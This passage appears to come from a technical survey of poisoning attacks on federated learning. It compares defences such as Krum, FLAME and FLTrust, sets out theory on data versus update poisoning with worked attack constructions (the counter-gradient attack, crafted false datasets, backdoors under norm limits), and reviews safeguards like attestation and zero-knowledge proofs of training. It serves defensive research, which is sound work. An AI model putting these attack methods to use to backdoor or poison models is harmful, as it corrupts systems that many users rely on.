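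The table shows percentages averaged over both training methods and both divisions of the data. Without an attack, accuracy averaged over the defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the ones it keeps and adds noise.

| Defence | Accuracy under update poisoning, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 |
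|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
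| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

FLTrust and DnC protected accuracy best against update poisoning. Krum and Multi-Krum were much better at stopping targeted attacks, and FLAME did reasonably well at both. FLTrust worked against both kinds of attack on MNIST, but almost half of the targeted attempts against it succeeded on CIFAR-10.

The geometric median barely reduced targeted attacks. It limits the influence of distant updates, but an update with a backdoor may be close enough to the honest ones to keep most of its weight. Krum drops such an update if its score is too high. This advantage can disappear against an attacker who prepares for Krum, as in the backdoor version of the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

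The fixed-trigger backdoor was the most successful targeted attack on average, at 73% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, ahead of model replacement at 58% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity, because the more elaborate attacks need settings that suit each dataset and training method. The malicious clients also poisoned about a third of their pictures. Clients can therefore plant a strong backdoor even if they follow the local training procedure honestly, but the result does not establish that update poisoning is weaker, since a determined attacker would tune the settings.

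Uneven data made almost every defence worse. Against update poisoning, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, while the next best defence averaged around 66%. Bucketing combined with Krum was designed for uneven data, but it did worse overall than the plain mean. One reason may be that grouping clients can increase the share of corrupted inputs. In the tests with 20 clients, four were malicious. With groups of two, they could corrupt up to four of the ten averages, well above the quarter that the proof for Krum allows.

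Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% on MNIST. Against three strong update-poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. But against backdoors, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated the most and FLAME the least.

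## Is data poisoning provably weaker than update poisoning?

An update poisoner can return any update that a data poisoner can, so data poisoning cannot be the more powerful attack. Three theoretical results give different answers on whether it is strictly weaker, but all three can be true because they concern different algorithms and different measures of harm. A 2022 result shows that the two attacks are equivalent in a certain kind of federated learning. A 2024 result shows that they harm training about equally. A 2026 result shows that update poisoning can do more harm to a model's performance on new data.

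### Turning false gradients into false data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps a model of its own alongside the global model. Training minimises the sum, over all clients, of

Lₖ(vₖ) + λ‖w − vₖ‖²

Here w is the global model, vₖ is client k's own model, Lₖ is the loss of that model on the client's data, and λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the two models close. When λ is very large, all the models are nearly identical, as in ordinary federated learning. In each round, client k adjusts vₖ and returns 2λ(w − vₖ), the gradient of its penalty with respect to w. The server then moves w a small step against the sum of these gradients.

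Besides static data poisoning, the paper considers two attacks. In a gradient attack, which is a form of update poisoning, the attacker chooses the gradient to return in each round. In a model attack, the attacker keeps the client's own model fixed at some false v′ but otherwise follows the rules.

The theorem has two main assumptions: the clients' losses are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a client with enough data labelled by some model can recover that model to any desired accuracy. Under these assumptions, if a gradient attack can bring the global model to a target w* and its gradients converge, then some false dataset can bring the global model as close to w* as the attacker wants. The reverse also holds.

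The proof goes from gradients to a model, then from the model to data. Suppose ten clients fit y = vx with λ = ½. Nine honest clients have so much data that their own models stay at 0.5, and the attacker wants the global model at 2.

1. At w = 2, each honest client returns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which adds up to 13.5. The global model stays at 2 if the attacker returns −13.5.
2. A client whose own model is v′ returns w − v′. To return −13.5 at w = 2, it needs v′ = 15.5. In general, v′ = w* − g/(2λ), where g is the gradient at which the attack settles.
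3. The attacker labels many inputs with the model 15.5, for example by storing the answer 31 for the input 2. Honest training on these examples brings the client's own model close to 15.5 and the global model close to 2.

With convex losses, the end point of training does not depend on the path, so the false data only have to reproduce the final gradient the attacker would have sent, not all the earlier ones. This is why the theorem excludes attacks whose gradients never converge.

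Linear and logistic regression meet the condition that the model behind the labels can be recovered from enough data. Neural networks generally don't, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing the predictions. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still applies to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed, but the attacker must then find inputs that those layers turn into the values the attack needs. For whole networks, the only evidence comes from experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used pictures to imitate harmful gradients with mixed success.

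### The counter-gradient attack

The theorem is useful to an attacker only if a successful gradient attack exists. Farhadkhani and colleagues provide one, the counter-gradient attack. The attacker needs to know only the learning rate, the last two global models and the target. From the last change in the global model, the attacker works out the sum S of the other clients' gradients and assumes that they will return the same sum again. The attacker then returns

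g = (w − w*)/η − S

where η is the learning rate. If the guess about S is right, the global model lands exactly on w*.

In the example with ten clients, suppose η is 0.01 and the global model starts at 0.5. The attacker begins with S = 0 and returns −150, which moves the model to 2. The honest clients' gradients then total 13.5, which the attacker did not expect, and the model falls to 1.865. Over the next three rounds it moves to 2.012, 1.987 and 2.002, while the attacker's gradient settles at −13.5. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the attack reaches its target if the losses are convex and smooth, the learning rate is small enough and the honest clients fully adjust their own models in every round.

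The version with false data is less noticeable. A client whose own model is 15.5 returns −15 in the first round instead of −150, and its gradient then approaches −13.5.

Both versions rely on the squared penalty, under which a client's gradient grows with the distance between its own model and the global one. With the penalty λ‖w − vₖ‖, no gradient can be longer than λ, so one attacker cannot outweigh nine honest clients whose gradients point the other way. The equivalence theorem also covers this penalty, so the same limit applies to gradient attacks and data poisoning.

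### How much false data the attack needs

To test the attack, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits from MNIST. Ten honest clients held 6,000 pictures each. The attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 read as 0. The counter-gradient attack succeeded against the squared penalty and failed against the unsquared one.

The team then turned the successful attack into a dataset. Labelling random pictures with the false model might have required too many pictures, so they looked for ones that show most clearly where one class ends and the next begins. They moved random pictures to the region where the false model gives all ten labels equal probability, added a little noise and drew the labels from the false model. With 2,000 of these pictures, against 60,000 honest ones, the attacker completely relabelled the digits.

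The range check described earlier would reject the 2,000 pictures because they contained pixel values outside the normal range. A version with permitted pixel values worked just as well but needed far more pictures.

In linear regression, a single false example is enough, but its values must be very large when there are many clients. In the example with ten clients, the attacker could store the input 13.5 with the answer 210.25. With 999 honest clients instead of nine, the same construction requires the input 1,498.5 and the answer 2,248,500.25. The input grows in proportion to the number of clients, and the answer grows in proportion to the square of that number. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that simple outlier detection could catch such a point. The attacker could instead spread the attack over ordinary-sized examples, but the number needed would grow with the square of the number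 of clients.

Because of the equivalence, known limits on robust learning also apply to data poisoning. Let R be the largest distance between any two honest clients' preferred models. If f of n clients only falsify their data, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model ends up closer than R × f/(n − f) to the average of the honest clients' preferred models. That distance is about 11% of R when 10% of the clients are corrupted, and about 43% when 30% are.

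### Similar harm to training under robust rules

Robust aggregation rules protect against arbitrary updates, which might be excessive if attackers can only falsify data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, tested this objection mathematically. They measured the excess loss, which is the amount by which the final model's average loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible value. Their analysis assumes that

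- fewer than half of the n clients are corrupted
- every client draws a fresh example from its data distribution in each round
- gradients change with the parameters at a rate of at most L
- the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss, so the loss is flat only near its minimum
- the honest clients' gradients vary around their common average with a variance of at most G²
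- the gradients of single examples vary around their client's average with a variance of at most σ².

The flatness condition holds for some non-convex losses. A poisoned client may draw its examples from any distribution, but it follows the training protocol.

The table compares the best guarantee any algorithm of this type could give against data poisoning with what one algorithm achieves against update poisoning. In that algorithm, each client sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, and the server takes the trimmed mean. Q₀ is the initial excess loss, and all entries omit constant factors.

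| | Data poisoning, no algorithm can guarantee less | Update poisoning, achieved with momentum and the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss that never disappears | (f/n) × G²/μ | (f/n) × G²/μ |
| Rounds needed to come within ε of it | (1 + f)/n × σ²/(με) + (L/μ) ln(Q₀/ε) | (1 + f)/n × (L/μ) × σ²/(με) + (L/μ) ln(Q₀/ε) |

The remaining excess loss is of the same order in both cases. The number of rounds differs by a factor of L/μ in one term. The team suspects that no algorithm can avoid this factor for losses of this kind.

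Data poisoning can do this much damage because the server cannot tell corrupted clients from unusual honest ones, as in the earlier example with eight zeros and two ones. Attackers only have to store data that an unusual honest client might hold. A good robust rule stops update poisoning from doing much more damage than data poisoning can.

Update poisoning could still be many times worse than data poisoning, even with excess losses of "the same order". When 10% of the clients are corrupted, the constants in the proofs give an excess loss of at least 0.028 × G²/μ for the best algorithm under data poisoning, and at most 3.8 × G²/μ for the trimmed mean under update poisoning. At 40%, the corresponding figures are 0.17 and 162, which are too far apart for a useful comparison when almost half of the clients are corrupted.

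The result is also consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that the plain mean can beat robust rules against label flipping, because the poisoners here can store any data, not just false labels.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered poison spread over all clients. If b of the m examples on every client are false as well, the remaining excess loss is of the order

(f/n) × G²/μ + (b/m) × σ²/μ

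To achieve this, each client takes a trimmed mean of its own examples' gradients before it replies. Falsifying all the data on a tenth of the clients then adds about 0.1 × G²/μ to the error, while falsifying a tenth of the data on every client adds about 0.1 × σ²/μ. The team concludes that concentrating the poison on a few clients is worse when clients hold very different data. By these estimates, it is worse only if clients differ from one another more than the examples within a client do.

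### Sensitivity to a single example

A model's generalisation error is the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Experiments had often found larger generalisation errors under update poisoning than under data poisoning. It was unclear whether update poisoning is inherently stronger or whether the data-poisoning attacks in those experiments were weak.

Boudou and colleagues approached this question through uniform stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if running it on any two sets of honest data that differ in one example produces models whose expected losses differ by at most ε on every possible test example. The generalisation error is then also at most ε, because a model that hardly depends on any single example cannot have learned much that is peculiar to its training data.

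They studied gradient descent with the SMEA rule described earlier, which averages the group of n − f updates that disagree least. For a model with one parameter, these are the n − f values with the smallest variance. If f is 1 and the clients send 9, 10, 11, 13 and 1,000, the rule drops 1,000 and returns 10.75, the average of the rest. The rule is among the best available for limiting the optimisation error, as its (f, κ)-robustness guarantee shows.

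Suppose the loss is convex, its gradients are never longer than C, each client has m examples, and training runs for T rounds with learning rate γ. If f clients poison their data, the losses of the two models differ by at most

2γC²T × (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m))

and Boudou and colleagues construct a case in which the difference is of this order. If f clients return arbitrary updates and f is at least n/3, the difference can be at least

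γC²T × (1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f)) + 1/((n − f)m))

The last term in each formula comes from the changed example and is small when clients have a lot of data. Corrupted clients add instability of order f/(n − f) under data poisoning and of order √(f/(n − 2f)) or more under update poisoning. The table shows both for 15 clients. Its last two columns include the constants and give the added difference in loss in multiples of γC²T.

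| Corrupted clients | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − 2f)) | Most that data poisoning can add | Least that the worst update poisoning adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

The gap is modest when one third of clients are corrupted and grows without limit only as that share approaches one half. With 400 of 1,000 clients corrupted, the two expressions, ignoring constants, are 0.67 and 1.41. With 499 corrupted, they are 1.00 and 15.8.

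### How one example can change the result

SMEA has to choose between groups, and a data poisoner can exploit this. Suppose there are three clients, one of them corrupted, and C is 1. Client one is honest and returns 0, while the other two have data that produce the gradients −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets 0.495. If the poisoner then changes one of client one's 100 examples so that the client's gradient becomes −0.01, the closest pair is −0.01 and −1. Their average is −0.505, which reverses the direction of training.

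Boudou and colleagues prove that a data poisoner cannot do much better than this. In two runs that differ in one honest example, SMEA may choose different groups, but at most f members of one group are missing from the other. The members in both groups compute gradients of the same convex loss functions, except for the changed example, and steps along such gradients do not increase the distance between the two models. The members that differ can increase it, but no gradient is longer than C, so together they add at most 2γCf/(n − f) in each round. The argument applies to any rule that averages n − f updates, however it selects them.

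Under data poisoning, the added instability comes from how the robust rule selects clients. The plain mean always uses all clients, so it avoids this instability, but poisoned data can then move the model much further from a good solution. Boudou and colleagues do not know whether any robust rule can be as stable as the mean.

An update poisoner is not bound by the limit C and does not have to behave the same way in both runs. Suppose there are 15 clients, five of them corrupted, and C is again 1. Five honest clients return 1 and the other five return −1, so the honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. If the attackers all return 2, the group of ten clients with the smallest variance consists of the five attackers and the five honest clients that returned 1, with a variance of 0.25. SMEA averages this group, which gives 1.5, and leaves out the honest clients that returned −1.

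The attackers also watch one client, whose gradient falls slightly below 1 if one of its examples changes from 1 to 0. When that happens, they all return a huge number, SMEA excludes them, and the result is close to the honest average of 0. The runs with and without this change move apart by about 1.5γ in every round.

This is a deliberate worst case, in which the attackers see every message, recognise the effect of a single example and face honest clients who disagree as much as the assumptions permit. It shows a limit on what SMEA can guarantee rather than what an attacker would normally achieve.

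### From instability to errors on new data

An unstable algorithm doesn't necessarily generalise badly, because uniform stability only puts an upper limit on the generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues therefore constructed data distributions for which the generalisation error is exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f). In this case, they prove that some form of update poisoning causes a larger generalisation error than any data poisoning, by a factor of at least the order of

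(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f))

when f is at least n/3. The factor is 2 at one third and exceeds √n/2 close to one half, again without constants. Since the construction divides the instability by 4(n − f), however, the errors themselves can be small even when one is several times the other.

They also simulated this case with 15 clients, one example per client and five rounds. According to the formulas, with five corrupted clients the generalisation error is at most 0.15 under data poisoning and at least 0.20 under the worst update poisoning. With seven, the bounds are 0.31 and 0.38. The simulated data poisoning came close to its upper bound, and the simulated update poisoning exceeded its lower bound. The simulation confirms the calculations but uses the same artificial loss and data as the proof, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a real model.

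### Why the results are compatible

| | Equivalence theorem (2022) | Optimisation comparison (2024) | Stability comparison (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Which global models an attacker can reach | Excess loss for honest clients | Sensitivity to one example, and generalisation error |
| Loss | Convex, with a separate model per client | Smooth, and flat only near its minimum | Convex and smooth, with gradients of limited length |
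| Honest data | Fixed datasets | Fresh examples in each round | Fixed datasets |
| Aggregation | Sum of the gradients | Trimmed mean for the guarantee, any rule for the limit | SMEA |
| Update poisoning | Only if the gradients settle | Any updates | Any updates |
| Result | Both attacks can reach the same models | Harm of the same order | Update poisoning can do more harm if f is at least n/3 |

In the equivalence theorem, the attacker can choose the false data after seeing everyone else's data. In the example with 15 clients, the attackers respond differently to two nearly identical honest datasets. A data poisoner would need a different false dataset for each, but uniform stability keeps the false data the same in both runs. The equivalence theorem also sets no limit on the size of the false examples, whereas with C = 1 no permitted example has a gradient of 2.

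Boudou and colleagues describe the 2022 result as applying only to plain averaging. That description is slightly too narrow, because the unsquared penalty limits each client's influence, much as the geometric median does. However, the theorem doesn't cover rules that discard updates, such as SMEA or the trimmed mean.

The 2024 comparison found no such gap because it concerns how well the server can estimate the direction that lowers the loss. Disagreement among honest clients already limits this estimate, and the trimmed mean's guarantee does not rely on poisoned updates coming from data. The comparison also assumes fresh examples in every round, so the model has no fixed dataset to overfit. Phones that train on stored data and hospitals with archives are closer to the fixed-dataset setting.

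None of the three papers compares data poisoning with update poisoning for backdoors under a robust aggregation rule. The 2024 paper leaves targeted attacks to future work. The target model in the 2022 theorem could contain a backdoor, but the theorem applies only in the convex setting and when the aggregation rule doesn't discard updates.

### Where adaptive data poisoning falls

The 2026 theorem assumes that data poisoners fix their data before training, so it does not cover adaptive data poisoning. The 2024 comparison extends to adaptive data poisoning because its limit on what any algorithm can guarantee holds even when poisoners have fixed data distributions, and its guarantee holds for arbitrary updates. Adaptive data poisoning is between these two in strength, so the remaining excess loss is of the same order.

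The proof by Boudou and colleagues suggests an answer for stability, though this is an inference and not a published result. Adaptive poisoners can use different data in the two runs, so the argument about shared group members does not apply to them. Their gradients still cannot be longer than C, so the f poisoners could add at most another 2γCf/(n − f) to the distance between the models in each round. This would double the limit for static data poisoning but leave it at the order of f/(n − f).

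The example with 15 clients suggests that the doubling can happen. Suppose the five poisoners use data with gradient 1 in the first round. The changed example slightly alters the next global model, so the poisoners can tell the two runs apart. From then on, they keep the gradient at 1 in one run and switch it to −1 in the other. In each run, SMEA groups them with the five honest clients whose gradients are closest to theirs, so the average is about 1 in one run and exactly −1 in the other.

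| Attack by five of 15 clients | Distance added between the runs per round, in multiples of γ |
|---|---|
| Static data poisoning | About 1 at most |
| Adaptive data poisoning | About 2 |
| Update poisoning | Almost 4, if the attackers return values just below 3 in one run and just above −3 in the other |

The argument for the adaptive limit uses only the length of the false updates, so the limit would also apply to an update poisoner if the server clipped every update to length C before using SMEA. The order-of-magnitude gap near one half would then come from oversized updates, not from the attacker's freedom to choose their direction.

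### What is unknown below one third

The proof of the gap does not work when fewer than a third of the clients are corrupted. With four attackers among 15 clients, SMEA averages a group of 11 updates. If six honest clients return 1 and five return −1, the attackers and the six clients returning 1 supply only ten updates, so the group must include at least one −1 from an honest client. This raises the group's variance and limits how extreme the false updates can be.

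In this range, Boudou and colleagues prove that update poisoning can add instability of at least the order of f/(n − 2f) and at most the order of √(f/(n − f)). For 100 clients, without constants, this gives:

| Corrupted clients | Data poisoning | Update poisoning, proven minimum | Update poisoning, proven maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| 25 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.577 |

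With one corrupted client in a hundred, update poisoning might add either about as much instability as data poisoning or about ten times as much. In the simulation, update poisoning caused clearly larger errors than data poisoning when one to four of the 15 clients were corrupted. But the simulation used only one number of clients, so it cannot show whether the gap stays a constant factor or widens as the corrupted share shrinks.

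## Which safeguards take a capability away from the attacker?

Robust aggregation rules limit the harm from corrupted updates, but an operator can also try to remove the attacker's ability to produce them. For example, an update poisoner who has to prove that every update came from running the training procedure correctly can do no more than a data poisoner.

### Data write: checking where data come from

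A camera can sign each picture with a secret key stored in its chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the training program accepts only signed pictures, an attacker can't edit stored pictures or insert artificial ones. This would stop the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, which adjusts pixels to produce a harmful gradient. But the attacker can still photograph a screen showing an altered picture, or put a sticker on a real object to serve as a trigger.

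The camera's signature does not cover the label, which usually comes from a person. A hospital could require a second doctor to sign each diagnosis, and a bank could certify which transactions are genuine. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs about training to such records of where the data came from. Certification works only if the people doing it are honest and competent. Nobody can certify that the users of a phone keyboard meant what they typed.

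Account controls make it harder for one person to control many clients, but they don't prevent a client from changing its data. If 10,000 honest clients take part and every client has equal weight, an attacker needs about 1,111 accounts to hold a tenth of the total weight. If each account requires a phone number that costs $5, the attack costs about $5,600.

### Model read: hiding the model during training

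The server can encrypt the global model so that only a trusted execution environment on the client can decrypt it. Training then happens inside this environment, and the device's owner can supply data but can't see the model. The adaptive poisoner in the ten-client example would not know when to switch labels. The protection ends when the operator releases the model.

Google's newest system moves training off the phones and into trusted hardware on the server. A phone no longer needs to receive the model during training, run the training program or help compute the aggregate, so its owner keeps only one of the four capabilities, data write. But users have to trust the server's hardware with their data.

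### Model write: attestation

With remote attestation, the server can check which program a device is running before it accepts an update:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the device's security chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the device loads the training program, the hardware computes a hash of it.
3. The server sends a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hash together with this number.
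5. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the genuine program.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The device must also protect the program after loading it, because an attacker who can alter its memory could change the update later. A trusted execution environment is meant to provide this protection.

Trusted hardware can also be attacked. Two attacks published in 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, use equipment that cost less than $1,000 to recover attestation keys from server processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. With a stolen key, an attacker can falsely certify any program. The attacks require physical access, which a client's owner always has. Hospitals and banks may well train on servers of this type, but the attacks do not show that phones fail in the same way.

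Some older phones cannot attest. Excluding them may bias the model, because their owners may differ from other users. If the server admits them without a check, an attacker can avoid attestation by pretending to have an old phone. A compromise is to aggregate their updates separately and clip the group's average. If the group has a tenth of the total weight and the clipping limit is 1, it can shift the global model by at most 0.1 per round, however many attackers it contains. The server needs only the group's sum, so the method works with secure aggregation. However, a single attacker can send an update large enough to outweigh those from the group's honest phones.

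### How a proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In a proof of training, the statement is that a client obtained its update by running the agreed program on data it had committed to. This requires no trusted hardware:

1. The client combines its dataset with a random number and sends the server a short value computed from both. This commitment hides the data, and the client can't later find other data that match it.
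2. The server sends the global model and the training settings.
3. The client trains and commits to the resulting update.
4. The client computes a proof that the dataset, the global model and the update satisfy every equation in the training program.
5. The server checks the proof, which takes much less work than repeating the training.

The server can check an equation between hidden numbers. For example, a client can commit to a value v by picking a random number r and sending the remainder of 2ᵛ × 3ʳ after division by 23. If the client's label is 5 and the global model is 8, its gradient should be 3, because the gradient is the model minus the label, as in the example with ten clients.

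- For the label 5, the client picks r = 4. The remainder of 32 × 81 is 16.
- For the gradient 3, it picks r = 2. The remainder of 8 × 9 is 3.

Multiplying two commitments adds both the values inside them and their random numbers. So 16 × 3 should match a commitment to 8 with the random number 4 + 2 = 6. The client reveals only the 6, and the server checks that 16 × 3 and 2⁸ × 3⁶ both leave a remainder of 2. This confirms that the label and the gradient add up to 8 without revealing either one to the server. With numbers this small, a client could cheat by trying out possibilities, so real systems use numbers with around 250 binary digits.

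Training a neural network involves a huge number of equations, and checking them one by one would take too long. Proof systems therefore combine them. Let e₁ to eₙ be the errors in the equations, all of which should be zero. After the client has committed to its intermediate results, the server picks a random number x and the client has to show that

e₁ + e₂x + e₃x² + … + eₙxⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is nonzero, at most n − 1 values of x satisfy this equation. With a billion equations and 2²⁵⁰ possible values of x, a cheater has practically no chance of succeeding.

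*ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such proofs for a method based on decision trees, lists three guarantees. First, an honest participant can produce a valid proof. Second, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the program generates the model. Third, the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments. In the general scheme in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the participant keeps the training examples and labels private and outputs a commitment to the new parameters along with the proof. In federated learning, the server must also check that the update in the proof is the one that enters the aggregation, because otherwise a client could prove one update and submit another.

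### Which attack remains

A proof of training limits the attacker to static or adaptive data poisoning, depending on when clients commit to their data. If they must commit before the first round and use the same dataset throughout, the server accepts only updates of the form Φ(w, H; D′ₖ), which is static data poisoning. If they may commit to new data after seeing each global model, the update becomes Φ(w, H; D″ₖ(w)), which is adaptive data poisoning. Fixing the dataset helps only if the client cannot choose which of its examples to use.

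In the example with ten clients, the update poisoner could not prove that honest training produced the gradient 49.5, because no permitted label gives that gradient. The proof must also show that the label is within the permitted limit, because honest training on the label −54.5 would do the same damage.

Boudou and colleagues recommend requiring proofs that a client's data are within the allowed range and match the dataset it committed to at the start. These proofs would rule out the oversized and changing updates that caused the gap they found between update poisoning and data poisoning. They add that robust learning methods are still necessary because the proofs do not prevent data poisoning. For example, a client can commit to pictures of dogs labelled "cat" and then prove that it trained on them.

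### What proofs of training cost

Producing a proof of training takes much longer than checking it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) tested an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 examples. Each training step took 15 minutes to prove. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. At 15 minutes per step, a client that takes 50 local steps per round would need 12.5 hours to prove each round, or 52 days for 100 rounds.

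Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that proving the whole training process takes more work as the number of steps grows, and they propose a method that avoids this. Training fewer parameters also saves work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proves only the training of a small set of parameters added to an existing language model. Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove in its smaller setting, so 50 steps would take 14 minutes. The proof also needed 23.6 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any phone has.

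Liang, Guo and colleagues (October 2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still considered proofs of full training too computationally demanding for large language models. They prove only how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't adapt the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

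A proof of good performance does not take model write access away from an attacker, because it doesn't show how the client produced the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) calls its method "ZKPoT", the usual abbreviation for a zero-knowledge proof of training. But its clients prove only their models' accuracy on public test data, so a model with a backdoor could pass.

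### Proofs that limit the size of an update

A proof that takes less computation shows only that an update is no longer than a set limit. This enforces norm bounding under secure aggregation, where the server cannot measure the updates itself. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each client commits to every value in its update and proves that each lies within a permitted range. To limit the length of the whole update, the client also proves that the squares of the values sum to less than a set limit.

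The second proof is not enough by itself, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps at 100, a client could submit the value 30, whose square, 900, wraps around to 0, and the update would seem to have zero length. RoFL therefore also requires proof that each value is small enough to prevent this.

When RoFL limits only the individual values, the server can save work by checking a random selection of them, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. If 1% of the values exceed the limit and the server checks 500, it has about a 0.7% chance of missing them all. Checking only a selection isn't safe for the limit on total length, because a single unchecked value can make the sum of squares wrap around.

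*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any check that the server can write as a public calculation on one client's update, which could include comparing it with a reference update that the server publishes. Each client splits its update into secret fragments, and the other clients jointly check a proof about the fragments without seeing the update. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a model for handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds per round to train and reached the same accuracy as without an attack.

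However, the work per client in EIFFeL grows with the square of the number of clients, so ten times as many clients means about 100 times as much work for each. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work for large groups but supports only certain limits on the updates. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) notes that neither RoFL nor ACORN supports Byzantine-robust aggregation. With either, the server can reject an oversized update, but it still adds up the rest.

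### Aggregation access: catching false masks

In RoFL, clients also commit to their masks, which lets the server detect false ones like the mask client C used in the earlier secure aggregation example. The server checks that the committed masks add up to the total mask the protocol removes at the end. If they don't, it abandons the round and continues with other clients. An attacker can therefore no longer falsify the sum but can still waste rounds.

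*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes invalid contributions and completes the round, so malicious clients can affect the result only by submitting false values within the permitted range. A version of ACORN does the same, but with 1,000 clients it needs 9 to 13 message exchanges, compared with three for Armadillo. Phones can drop out at every additional exchange. Armadillo's guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol and that only a small share of clients are malicious.

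The geometric median needs an additional check, because clients also report their own weights. A client could prove that it calculated its weight correctly from the update it committed to, or it could calculate the weight in trusted hardware (a secure enclave). Pillutla and colleagues note that combining their method with secure enclaves could make it robust even to clients that misbehave during aggregation.

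The table compares how long proofs about training and proofs about an update's size take. The tests used different machines, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Method | What the client proves | Amount tested | Proving time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB proof |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every step for a few added parameters | 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) | 16.8 seconds per step | 4.1 MB proof for the whole run |
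| RoFL | Each value is within a limit | 8,192 values | 5.5 seconds | 1.05 MB proof and 0.52 MB update |
| ACORN | The update is within set limits | 250,000 values | Under 80 seconds in total | About 10% more than without the proof |
| Armadillo | The update is within set limits and correctly encrypted | About 16,000 values | About 15 seconds | 0.66 MB in total |

Proving takes about 15 seconds in Armadillo on a single thread of a laptop processor, with about eight seconds for the limits and seven for the rest of the protocol. If that time kept growing in proportion to the number of values, an update with 1.6 million values would take about 25 minutes. The paper excludes very large models from its scope.

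### What an attacker can do within the limit

Limiting the length of updates works well against attacks that rely on a single huge update. Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who controlled one client in one round planted a backdoor by scaling up that client's update when there was no limit, but a suitable limit stopped the attack.

Attackers who took part in every round did better, depending on which inputs they targeted. Attacks on common inputs, such as an ordinary 7 that the attacker wanted the model to read as a 1, stayed below 10% success under the limit because honest clients kept correcting the error. Attacks on rare inputs reached 50% success with one malicious client per round. This took 75 rounds for 7s with a European-style crossbar and 500 for aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours, which the attacker wanted the model to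 classify as trucks. Adding an artificial trigger to common pictures made them behave like rare ones.

Within the limit, replacing the update was only moderately more effective than poisoning the data. Against common targets, data poisoning achieved at least 60% of update poisoning's success rate. The proof therefore provides part of the protection of a proof of training with much less overhead. But the attacker can still choose the direction of an update, as in the "little is enough" attack.

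If the operator sets the limit too high, attackers can still scale up their updates, and if it is too low, honest clients lose much of theirs and training slows down. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median update length that clients reported, so it shrinks as honest updates get shorter.

### Which safeguards also catch hardware faults?

A proof of training should catch a miscalculating chip because a wrong intermediate result violates one of the proof's equations. This includes repeatable errors, such as those of the faulty core at Facebook. When the proof fails, the server rejects the update, so the fault leads to a missing contribution. The server would also reject a correct update if the chip made its mistake while computing the proof. A client with the wrong learning rate also fails the check, provided the proof covers the training settings.

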